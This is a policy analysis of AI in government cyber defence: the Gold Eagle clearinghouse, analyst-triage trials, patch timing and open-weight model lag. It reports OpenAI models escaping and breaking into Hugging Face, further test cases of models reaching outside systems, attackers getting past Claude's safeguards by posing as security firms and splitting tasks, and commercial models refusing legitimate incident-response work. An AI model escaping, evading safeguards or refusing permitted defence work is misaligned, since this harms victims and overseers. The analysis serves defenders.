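Executive Order 14409 also created a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports, which the government named Gold Eagle. It is meant to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, confirm the flaws they find, and get patches first to the systems that most need them. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA. Gold Eagle launched on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline in the order.

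*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, describes how the Gold Eagle platform handles reports from people who have used AI to find software flaws. The platform collects these reports and uses frontier AI to sort them. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a tool to identify duplicates and help with validation, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Gold Eagle then sends selected reports to VINCE, a website that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has run since 2020. There the finder can discuss the flaw privately with the software's developer and with professional coordinators, who help arrange a patch and a date for publishing the details.

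CISA and the coordinators at Carnegie Mellon already rank flaws with a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. An analyst answers questions such as whether attackers are already using the flaw and how much harm they could do, and the answers, rather than a numerical score, determine how quickly to act. By late July the government had not said whether Gold Eagle would rank reports this way.

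Much of this system is old, as the Carnegie Mellon team has coordinated disclosures since 1988. The main addition is that reports are now sorted before they reach VINCE. That could be useful, because open-source maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle, and Anthropic found that many of its own reports described the same bugs. Luta Security, a vulnerability disclosure consultancy, argues that AI now produces reports far faster than people can check them and repair the flaws. It says a clearinghouse could help if it confirmed findings and removed duplicates before maintainers saw them, and then sent the fixes to everyone affected.

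Gold Eagle has no power to make a company report a flaw, write a patch or install one. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the launch announcement did not explain what commitments to patch, if any, participants would make. The announcement also left open which companies would take part, how the scheme would choose software to test and how long the findings would stay confidential. CISA could issue a directive to make a civilian agency act on a Gold Eagle finding, but it would have to persuade the private owner of a power grid to do so.

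### Why companies may hold back

The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, but also thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to fix first. Before the launch, a commentary in CyberScoop warned that the clearinghouse might gather information and hold meetings like a committee, but stall once it had to do more than find bugs.

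Companies also have to be willing to share what they find. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration agency USCIS, called this potentially one of the biggest challenges. Banks have a particular reason to hesitate. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a lawyer's warning that submitting vulnerabilities could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. For example, if a bank reported a flaw in its payment system and thieves used it a month later, the dated report would be evidence that the bank had known about it.

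The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that meet its conditions from liability for sharing information, exempts that information from public-records requests and preserves legal privilege. But K&L Gates warns that a report sent through a university's platform may not count as sharing with the government. The protection also might not last, because Congress had let the Act lapse in September 2025 and then extended it for short periods. When Gold Eagle launched, the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

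Independent researchers who report flaws depend on a Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. The department can change that policy, and the policy does not stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting. K&L Gates also notes that the Software Engineering Institute has to disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, the Pentagon. The Pentagon oversees the NSA, so a company might reasonably ask who else will see a flaw before a patch exists.

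The launch announcement said Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but it gave no numbers, and the government does not appear to have published any by early December 2026. The most useful figures would be how many duplicates Gold Eagle had removed, how many of the remaining flaws developers had patched, and how soon infrastructure operators had installed the patches.

### Paying for neglected maintenance

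A company that pays to repair an open-source library also helps every competitor that uses it, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. A government can solve this problem by paying for repairs, even if it has no frontier model. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, already pays for the upkeep of widely used open-source software.

Executive Order 14409 directs the White House budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes have money for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection". Models already detect flaws well, and the order does not mention paying maintainers to repair them. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did reward patches, but the prizes went to the teams that built the AI systems.

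The US government has also neglected some of the shared infrastructure it funds. CISA pays for the CVE catalogue, which gives each flaw a standard name so that developers, security teams and scanning tools can identify it consistently. The programme nearly shut down in 2025 because of a contracting failure. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reports that AI tools are now flooding the catalogue with new flaws and drastically reducing the quality of its data. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, June 2026) describes a plan to write CISA's responsibility for CVE into law through the annual defence bill. A reliable catalogue would help every defender, including the many who will never use Mythos.

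### CISA's capacity

Every flaw that a model finds creates work for people. CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The president's budget proposal for the following year would have cut up to $707 million and 766 more full-time jobs, about a quarter of the remaining staff. In April Andersen told lawmakers that the agency's resources were "more limited than I would like".

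By late May there were signs of a reversal. Andersen had told employees that CISA planned to hire, and in June the executive order instructed the government's personnel office to expand its recruitment of cybersecurity specialists. But experienced people were still leaving. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws, was about to depart after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

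CISA also struggled to respond to a security failure of its own. A contractor had left dozens of the agency's internal passwords and keys in a public code repository for almost six months. Krebs (2026), in *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak*, reports that after learning of the leak in May, CISA took more than 48 hours to cancel the keys to its cloud servers and many other important secrets. The agency blamed the complexity of its systems and their connections to those of its partners. Because CISA already knew what was wrong, a better model for finding flaws would not have made the response faster. Andersen made a similar point about AI in general in June: "Nothing's a magic wand when it comes to vulnerability remediation".

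### NATO, Britain and the European Union

Allied governments have published even less about results. OpenAI's figure for NATO, up to 300 billion tokens in a month, measures how much text its models processed, not how many flaws NATO's staff fixed with the output. Anthropic had also extended Project Glasswing to partners in other countries by June, according to Defense One.

On 15 July Britain's National Cyber Security Centre joined the American agencies CISA and the NSA, and Dutch and Japanese organisations, in publishing guidance on best practice for disclosing software flaws, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Shared guidance should make it easier for somebody who finds a flaw in one country to report it to a developer in another, whether or not either uses AI.

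The European Union relies more on legal duties. Its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires makers of software and connected devices to deal with vulnerabilities and supply security updates. The law set September 2026 as the start date for reporting flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and December 2027 for most other requirements. It is therefore too early to judge whether the Act speeds up repairs, but it gives European authorities a power over private companies that Gold Eagle lacks.

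### How much of the repair work needed government access?

Very little of the documented repair work required a government agency to run a model. Mozilla's 271 fixes, the 2,100 by Claude Security's customers and the 629 in open-source projects did not, and Microsoft issued its own 622 fixes in July. For government systems, the public evidence consists of CISA's "large number" of flaws and an unknown number in classified systems, with no count of repairs for either.

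Agencies have good reason to keep quiet about flaws in classified systems, so the missing figures do not prove that the agencies achieved little. One repair in such a system could matter as much as hundreds elsewhere. Outsiders cannot do that work without an invitation, so the case for giving a frontier model to the teams that protect those systems is fairly strong.

For other software, the Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues against a state-run clearinghouse, warning that it could encourage groupthink and let companies capture their regulators. The paper prefers decentralised disclosure led by the AI industry, with Project Glasswing as its example. Companies have repaired their own code quickly, which supports that view. Glasswing is a much less convincing example for open-source software, where about seven in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported had no known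 patch by November. Open-source maintainers need people to check reports and money for repairs, and a government could provide both without running Mythos.

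## Does AI help governments detect, understand and stop attacks?

Patches close known ways into a system, but some attackers will still get in. Defenders then need threat intelligence to notice them and warn the next target. AI makes part of this work much faster, but most of the trials come from companies that sell the tools, and none comes from a government cyber agency. In the two best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, the evidence that identified the attacker was in an AI company's records, which the victims could not see.

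### From a log entry to a warning

Threat intelligence starts with samples of malicious software and logs, the automatic records that computers keep of logins, network connections and programs. Detection software raises an alert when a log entry matches a rule. Analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks, then decide whether the alert reflects a real attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) says that analysts can face tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins.

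*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at a large university, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. When a laptop contacts a suspicious internet address, the analyst looks up the address in threat-intelligence services, searches the logs for the internal connection, works out which device made it, and finds the device's owner. Each search depends on the result of the previous one, and analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. The decision takes only a small part of the time, so a model that can run the searches saves a lot of labour.

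If the alert is real, investigators reconstruct how the intruder got in, which passwords they took and which machines they reached. A model can read thousands of log entries and decode the commands in them, but only if those logs were kept.

Identifying the attacker is harder, because attackers rent servers and often use the same public tools as everyone else. Investigators may need records from the company whose server or account the attacker used, and if the company doesn't consent, they need legal authority to get them. To warn others, somebody has to know who is at risk and have permission to share the evidence, and the recipients have to trust the warning.

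### How much faster do analysts work with AI?

In the largest of the recent trials, Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested 167 professional analysts on queues of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked unaided. Another saw the emails in an order chosen by Microsoft's AI agent, along with the agent's verdicts and reasons.

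Bono calculates that the agent lets analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This assumes the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts skip every email it labels harmless, which is how the product works. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, the figure falls to about three times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from skipping emails, and the rest comes from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

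The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, ran a trial with Dropzone AI, which sells an AI tool for investigating security alerts. The trial randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two cloud-security alerts with or without the tool. Those who had it finished 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other. The Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* reports that they reached the right conclusion 97% and 85% of the time, compared with 68% and 63% for those without it. The trial covered only two alerts, and neither resembled a long intrusion by a skilled group.

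Experts may gain less from AI than beginners. In an earlier Microsoft trial, 149 novices worked about 26% faster with AI, although the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cautions that Microsoft was evaluating its own product. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the economics of these tools, cites a trial in which experts were about 26% slower with AI on one response task. The paper also notes that the field has no standard benchmark for efficiency.

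*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's study of how well a model writes the summary that closes an investigation. Google analysts compared pairs of summaries of 50 real incidents, one written by a person and one by the model. In 211 comparisons, they found that the model's summary left out important details 35% of the time and contained factual errors 42% of the time. Analysts took an average of 250 seconds to edit the model's draft and 310 seconds to write a summary from scratch, but the sample was too small to show that the difference was real. Reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the original human summaries in 77% of comparisons. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, so a current one would probably make fewer errors.

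Banstola and colleagues tested an AI assistant on live work, with six university analysts using it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. The three who used it most saved an estimated 30–50% of their time. This estimate relies on the analysts' recollections, because nobody had timed the same work without AI.

The analysts kept at least some of the assistant's text in 91% of their reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67% of cases. The assistant labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule that flags a type of network tunnel. The analysts knew that students often set these up, but the assistant had no tool for finding this out. For most of the study the assistant ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model, on one machine inside the security centre, so such savings do not seem to require a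 frontier model.

Britain's AI Security Institute commissioned a more independent trial of AI for attackers from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people attempted hacking challenges with or without AI. No government appears to have published a similar trial with its own defenders.

### How often does AI miss an attack?

Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack, and gave AI agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. They tested five common agent designs. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. The agents often treated an empty search result as proof that nothing was wrong, and four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which their searches found no records. When one design had the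 agent review its own decisions, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into wrong ones.

The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence before it closes an alert. This system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the earlier designs. It worked almost as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model.

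This is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it looks. The researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts they used to test it. Two rules about web-server errors also produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no false alarms, so escalating every alert from those rules and ignoring the rest would have missed only five attack alerts (2.2%). The comparison shows that an agent's design matters a great deal, but it is weak evidence of how well the system would catch intruders who try to stay hidden.

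Another benchmark, *SIR-Bench* (2026), reports that an AI investigator caught 97.1% of 475 real attacks and rejected 73.4% of 319 false alarms. It estimates that human analysts typically catch 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. The human figures come from general operational data, not from tests on the same cases, so the AI's advantage is uncertain.

A person who checks the AI's work may not catch its mistakes. Bono altered some of the agent's verdicts so that it called malicious emails harmless. Analysts who saw these verdicts missed 46% of the emails, while unaided analysts missed 17%. Bono concludes that analysts may as well skip the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it. That may be sensible for ordinary phishing, but a government facing a foreign intelligence service has more reason to worry, because an email written to fool the agent would then never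 reach an analyst.

Many security teams have adopted AI without deciding how to check it. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of security operations centres use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Elastic sells security software to such teams.

### The Hugging Face investigation

AI helped Hugging Face detect a break-in by OpenAI's escaped models, but not quickly enough to prevent damage. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026 (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and it discovered the attack by connecting several of them, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But nobody had connected the warnings while the attack was still running, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the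 intrusion*. The intruder spent a weekend moving through several internal computer clusters. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

AI was much more useful once the investigation began. The company's AI agents turned the log of more than 17,000 events into a timeline, listed the passwords and keys the intruder touched, and separated real damage from decoys. They also extracted indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses that other defenders can look for in their own logs. Hugging Face estimates that this saved days. It had no manual investigation for comparison, but reading so many entries by hand would clearly have been slow.

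Anthropic's commercial models, Opus and Fable, refused much of the work. To analyse an attack, a responder has to give the model real attack commands and exploit code, and the safety filters could not identify the people asking as the victims. Hugging Face instead ran a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on its own servers, which kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

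Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but says this is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Ondrejka wants better access for defenders but concedes that vetting them does not remove the danger of misuse, since an intruder can steal a vetted user's login. Trusted access programmes could make commercial models refuse fewer of defenders' requests, but a defender has to join one before the emergency.

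Opus or Fable might have done the job better than GLM-5.2 if they had not refused, but nobody has published a comparison. An agency with secret logs would have the same reason as Hugging Face to keep the data on its own machines. It could do so with an open-weight model or a commercial model that the developer installs on a classified network.

### What AI companies can see

A company that runs a model can often see an attack through the attacker's use of the model. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

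Anthropic could see the instructions that the attackers gave Claude. The attackers had claimed to work for legitimate security firms and had split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

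A target's own logs would show the connections to its network, but not the attackers' instructions or the other 29 or so targets. Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, and would not have seen any work the attackers moved to another company's model or to an open-weight one. The public report is of limited use to other defenders because it does not list the internet addresses or malicious files they could search for. Anthropic may have given these details to the authorities and the victims privately.

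Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them used AI to make tools for attacks, such as malware. This figure covers only the people Anthropic caught, who may have been less careful than those it missed.

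Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide what it shares with the government.

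AI companies also hold evidence of break-ins by their own models. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its tests and found three more cases in which models had reached outside systems. Ondrejka notes that two of the affected organisations had not noticed. In such cases, the company that must warn the victim is also responsible for the harm, so it has a reason to delay or to reveal as little as possible.

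### What governments can see

Governments can get information about attacks that an AI company can't get just by building a better model. Intelligence agencies intercept foreign communications and break into foreign networks, so they may learn of an attack before anyone prompts a model. Police can seize servers and, with the right legal authority, make companies hand over records. An agency that receives reports from many industries may notice that the same intruder has broken into a bank and a water utility, which neither could easily discover alone.

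There is little public evidence about how well governments use AI on this material, or how quickly they pass on what they learn. At a hearing on 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said the central bank spends a lot of time with banks and other parts of government to keep up with the latest threats. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports no figures from her on the results. Intelligence agencies also have a reason to withhold details, which can reveal how they obtained the information.

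Companies have their own reasons to be cautious about sending the government detailed accounts of their weaknesses, because an intruder might read them. The Treasury runs Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, and in late November an intruder got into systems at the Treasury's financial-crimes unit. The unit took some of those systems offline. Bracken notes that the CIA and the FBI have also suffered recent breaches.

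### Better models or better information?

Hugging Face had a capable model and a log complete enough to reconstruct the attack, but it could not work out who was responsible. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model the intruder had used, and the evidence it lacked was at OpenAI.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, after the disclosure. On 19 July, OpenAI was investigating how its own models had escaped. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found during that investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI did not realise until then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

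Both companies had ample AI, but they still took four days from first contact to compare the right evidence. A routine way to exchange technical details could have shortened that delay, while a better model at Hugging Face probably would not have. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but the public timeline does not show that a government agency helped connect the two investigations.

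Some of the targets of the 2025 espionage campaign were government agencies. Access to Claude might have helped them search their own logs, but it would not have shown them the attackers' Claude accounts. They depended on Anthropic's willingness to tell them about those.

Models and shared information can still make each other more useful. If fifty companies sent CISA their logs after an attack, the agency would need to read them quickly, which AI does well. An agency therefore has the strongest case for its own model when it holds a lot of evidence that it cannot send elsewhere, such as intercepted communications. It is unclear whether that has to be a frontier model, since small open-weight models did well both in the university's security centre and in Tsegai and colleagues' test.

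Anthropic says it has offered models and technical support to more than half of US states and to large infrastructure operators, for purposes that include responding to attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). Its new infrastructure programme combines the models with Anthropic's engineers and threat research, and with security firms such as CrowdStrike and Dragos. A small utility probably needs all of these, but if its defences improve, it will be hard to tell how much the model contributed.

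## Does a defender's head start last long enough to matter?

A utility that gets a frontier model early is safer only if it fixes the flaws it finds before attackers can find them too. In autumn 2026 the best open-weight models were about half a year behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. That is long enough to repair and update a web browser several times, but too short for much open-source software and for many of the machines that run factories, power grids and water plants.

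### A simple model of the deadline

Let L be the length of the defender's head start, and T the time between a defender finding a flaw and somebody installing the patch on a particular system. The share of flaws closed in time is the probability that T is at most L.

Suppose, for illustration, that the repair time T follows an exponential distribution, so an open flaw has the same chance of being closed each day, however long it has been open. If the average of T is m, the share of flaws closed within a head start of L is 1 − e^(−L/m). With a head start of 6.5 months, defenders close about 42% of flaws in time if repairs take 12 months on average, and about 89% if they take 3 months.

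Only the ratio of the head start (L) to the repair time (m) matters, so halving the repair time has the same effect as doubling the head start. Either change would raise the 42% share to 66%. Governments have more influence over repair times than over the head start, since they can do little about when a foreign company publishes its next model. They can also lose part of the head start by getting access late. CISA got Mythos Preview about nine weeks after Anthropic announced it, and a delay of that length cuts the two shares to 31% and 77%.

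The model assumes that attackers find every remaining flaw the moment the head start ends. This understates the protection defenders gain, because attackers also need time and computing power to search. The model also leaves out what attackers learn from the patches themselves, which overstates the protection. It does not apply to biology, where defenders have to build laboratories and factories rather than remove flaws.

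### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are a useful marker for L because criminals can run them without a developer watching. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated the gap between open and closed models using an index that combines several cyber tests. The best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put this between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

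The estimate of six to seven months runs to October, but attackers did not have to wait that long. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The head start from GPT-5.4 to the end of August was between five and six months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap with its own tests. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months before on short tasks, but lagged by almost seven months on simulated attacks against whole networks. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". AISI's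 *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports in December that the gap "has broadly held". Kimi's weights came out in November, five months after Mythos 5. On general benchmarks the lag is shorter, at 93 days according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

The head start defenders gained from Mythos Preview may already be over. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and Epoch AI's index still places GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, so a little of the lead may have remained in September.

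Some attackers never had to wait for a capable model. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude, and a state might have an unpublished model of its own. Against such attackers, the head start L could be close to zero. Each new closed model gives defenders another head start, and by October the best ones scored 171 on Epoch AI's index. The new head start helps only with flaws that GLM-5.3 can't find.

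### How long do repairs take?

T can be short, as it is for Firefox. For 18 recent security fixes, Mozilla released a browser containing the repaired code a median of 19 days after publishing that code, according to *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). The browser then downloads the update automatically, and the user only has to restart it. Even with some weeks added for writing the fix, the total is well under the 3-month average in the illustration.

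Many open-source projects are closer to the 12-month case. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, at most 39% had a known patch by 2 November. If repairs took 12 months on average, 36% would be finished in that time. Even where a patch existed, users still had to install it.

Installation is the best-measured stage. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix a flaw after CISA listed it as exploited by attackers, up from 32 days a year earlier. They fully fixed only 26% of such flaws in 2025. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop.

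The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35% of the affected installations were still unrepaired 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024. Staff closed more flaws than ever, but the number of installations needing repair had grown almost eightfold in four years. Abbasi recommends automating repairs, and Qualys sells software that does this.

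Those records also show why an exponential distribution understates how many installations stay unrepaired. If 35% were unrepaired after 28 days and the rate of repair stayed constant, fewer than one in a thousand would be unrepaired after 6.5 months. Abbasi instead finds that 9%, or about 47 million installations, remain unrepaired with no near-term prospect of repair. A longer head start would do little for these installations, which need replacement, isolation from the network or an owner who knows they exist.

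### How a patch can alert attackers

Attackers can learn about a flaw from the update that fixes it. They compare the program before and after the update, then work out what mistake the change corrects. Next they write an input that crashes the old version but not the new one, which shows they have found the right flaw. The hardest step is usually turning the crash into control of the machine. Security researchers call a flaw that is already public an N-day.

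Specialists used to need weeks to work backwards from a patch to an exploit. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant patch. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave the AI model Mythos Preview 18 Firefox fixes. It produced a crash for 14 of them, 13 within 40 minutes, and built eight working exploits in about 12 hours. The first exploit took under an hour, so an attacker using the model on the day of the fix would have had an exploit 18 days before users could get the repaired browser.

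Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Mythos Preview still turned eight of 21 patches into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

Both tests left out part of a real attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the browser's JavaScript engine alone, without the sandbox around it, and the Windows exploits started from an account that the attacker already had on the machine.

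*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 under more realistic conditions. The model built web pages that could read a file from a visitor's computer in all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The whole project cost over $100,000, though much of that went on building a realistic test environment. For the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since patched. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about as much again.

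Before a patch is published, a system is safe until attackers find the flaw without a patch to guide them, which may take months or years. Once the patch is out, the system's owner has perhaps a few days to install it. Finding and patching flaws therefore helps owners who patch quickly, but may leave those who never patch worse off. A government that wants to use a head start well has reason to get patches installed, not just published, before similar models spread.

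Developers can shorten the time users are exposed. Ament and colleagues advise keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship, and Firefox and Chrome now update weekly. Xiao and colleagues prefer to have fewer flaws in the first place, for example by rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent memory errors.

Attackers were getting faster even before Mythos. In 2018, they began exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after a patch became available, according to estimates by Google's security company Mandiant. In 2024 they began an average of one day before the patch, and in 2025 seven days before, Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports. The security company Rapid7 found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on CISA's list fell from 8.5 days to five, according to Infosecurity Magazine's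 *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*.

Both averages leave out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits, so they do not mean that a typical flaw is dangerous within a week. They do show that skilled attackers without the newest models could find some zero-days before defenders did, which left defenders no head start on those flaws.

### Does AI favour attack or defence in the long run?

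Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe gave the most influential theoretical answer in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). They argue that when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, attackers benefit at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once effort is high, further increases help defenders, who eventually find nearly everything an attacker could.

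An example shows the effect and how much it depends on repair. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently has the same chance of finding any one of them. The table shows how many flaws attackers find and can still use, depending on what share of the flaws found by defenders is fixed in time.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Defenders close 100% | Defenders close 89% | Defenders close 42% |
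|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 56 |
| 100% | 0 | 11 | 58 |

Better models on both sides eventually reduce the danger if defenders close more than half of their findings in time. A rate of 89% meets that threshold, but at 42% better models always make the danger worse. Real searches are not independent, and defenders who get the same model before attackers do should find many of the same flaws first. Even so, Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimistic result depends on somebody installing the repairs.

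Andrew Lohn is more reluctant to give a single answer in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He treats the balance as the result of separate changes in many factors, such as how much software there is to defend, how well its owners harden it and what happens once an intruder is inside. On this view, AI could favour defence in browsers and attack in hospitals at the same time, which fits the repair times better than a single answer for all of cyberspace.

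Mozilla makes the strongest case for defence. *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) says browser makers had long accepted that they could not remove every exploitable flaw and tried only to make attacks expensive, but that now "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla's results support this, as it made about as many fixes in April as in the previous 14 months combined (CryptoSlate, *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Repairs also last, so an attacker who loses an exploit has to find another. But GLM-5.3 broke into six Firefox versions five months later, so even Mozilla still had work to do.

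The strongest argument that AI favours attackers is that it could help them even if they find no new flaws. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds most criminals back, and that a private AI agent could help them with many, such as breaking in, staying hidden and spreading across a network. One person could then supervise several intrusions at once. Patching would not stop intrusions that begin with a stolen password. In Verizon's data, exploiting a flaw was the most common way in, but it accounted for only 31% of breaches.

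Events in 2025 give this argument limited support. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches, and blames most successful intrusions on ordinary human and organisational failures. But models as capable as Mythos did not exist then. In October 2026, a wave of critical disclosures, which some called "Black October", strained incident response teams. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, with more people trying to patch the internet, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

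Defenders probably have better long-run prospects than attackers in software that has few owners and updates automatically. Elsewhere, the years before defenders gain the advantage matter more, and better models can weaken security during those years.

### Are the most dangerous targets the slowest to patch?

OpenAI's open letter on cyber defence names hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. Attacks on these services, or on the power grid, come closest to catastrophic misuse, and much of the equipment these services use is slow to patch. An engineer cannot restart a water pump's controller whenever an update arrives. According to SANS, a security training organisation, operators of industrial systems apply updates during planned maintenance, after weighing the risk to operations. Only 34% install vendor-validated patches on a schedule they have tested in advance.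 Xiao and colleagues put medical devices in the same group, because many have fixed maintenance periods or software that only the manufacturer can change.

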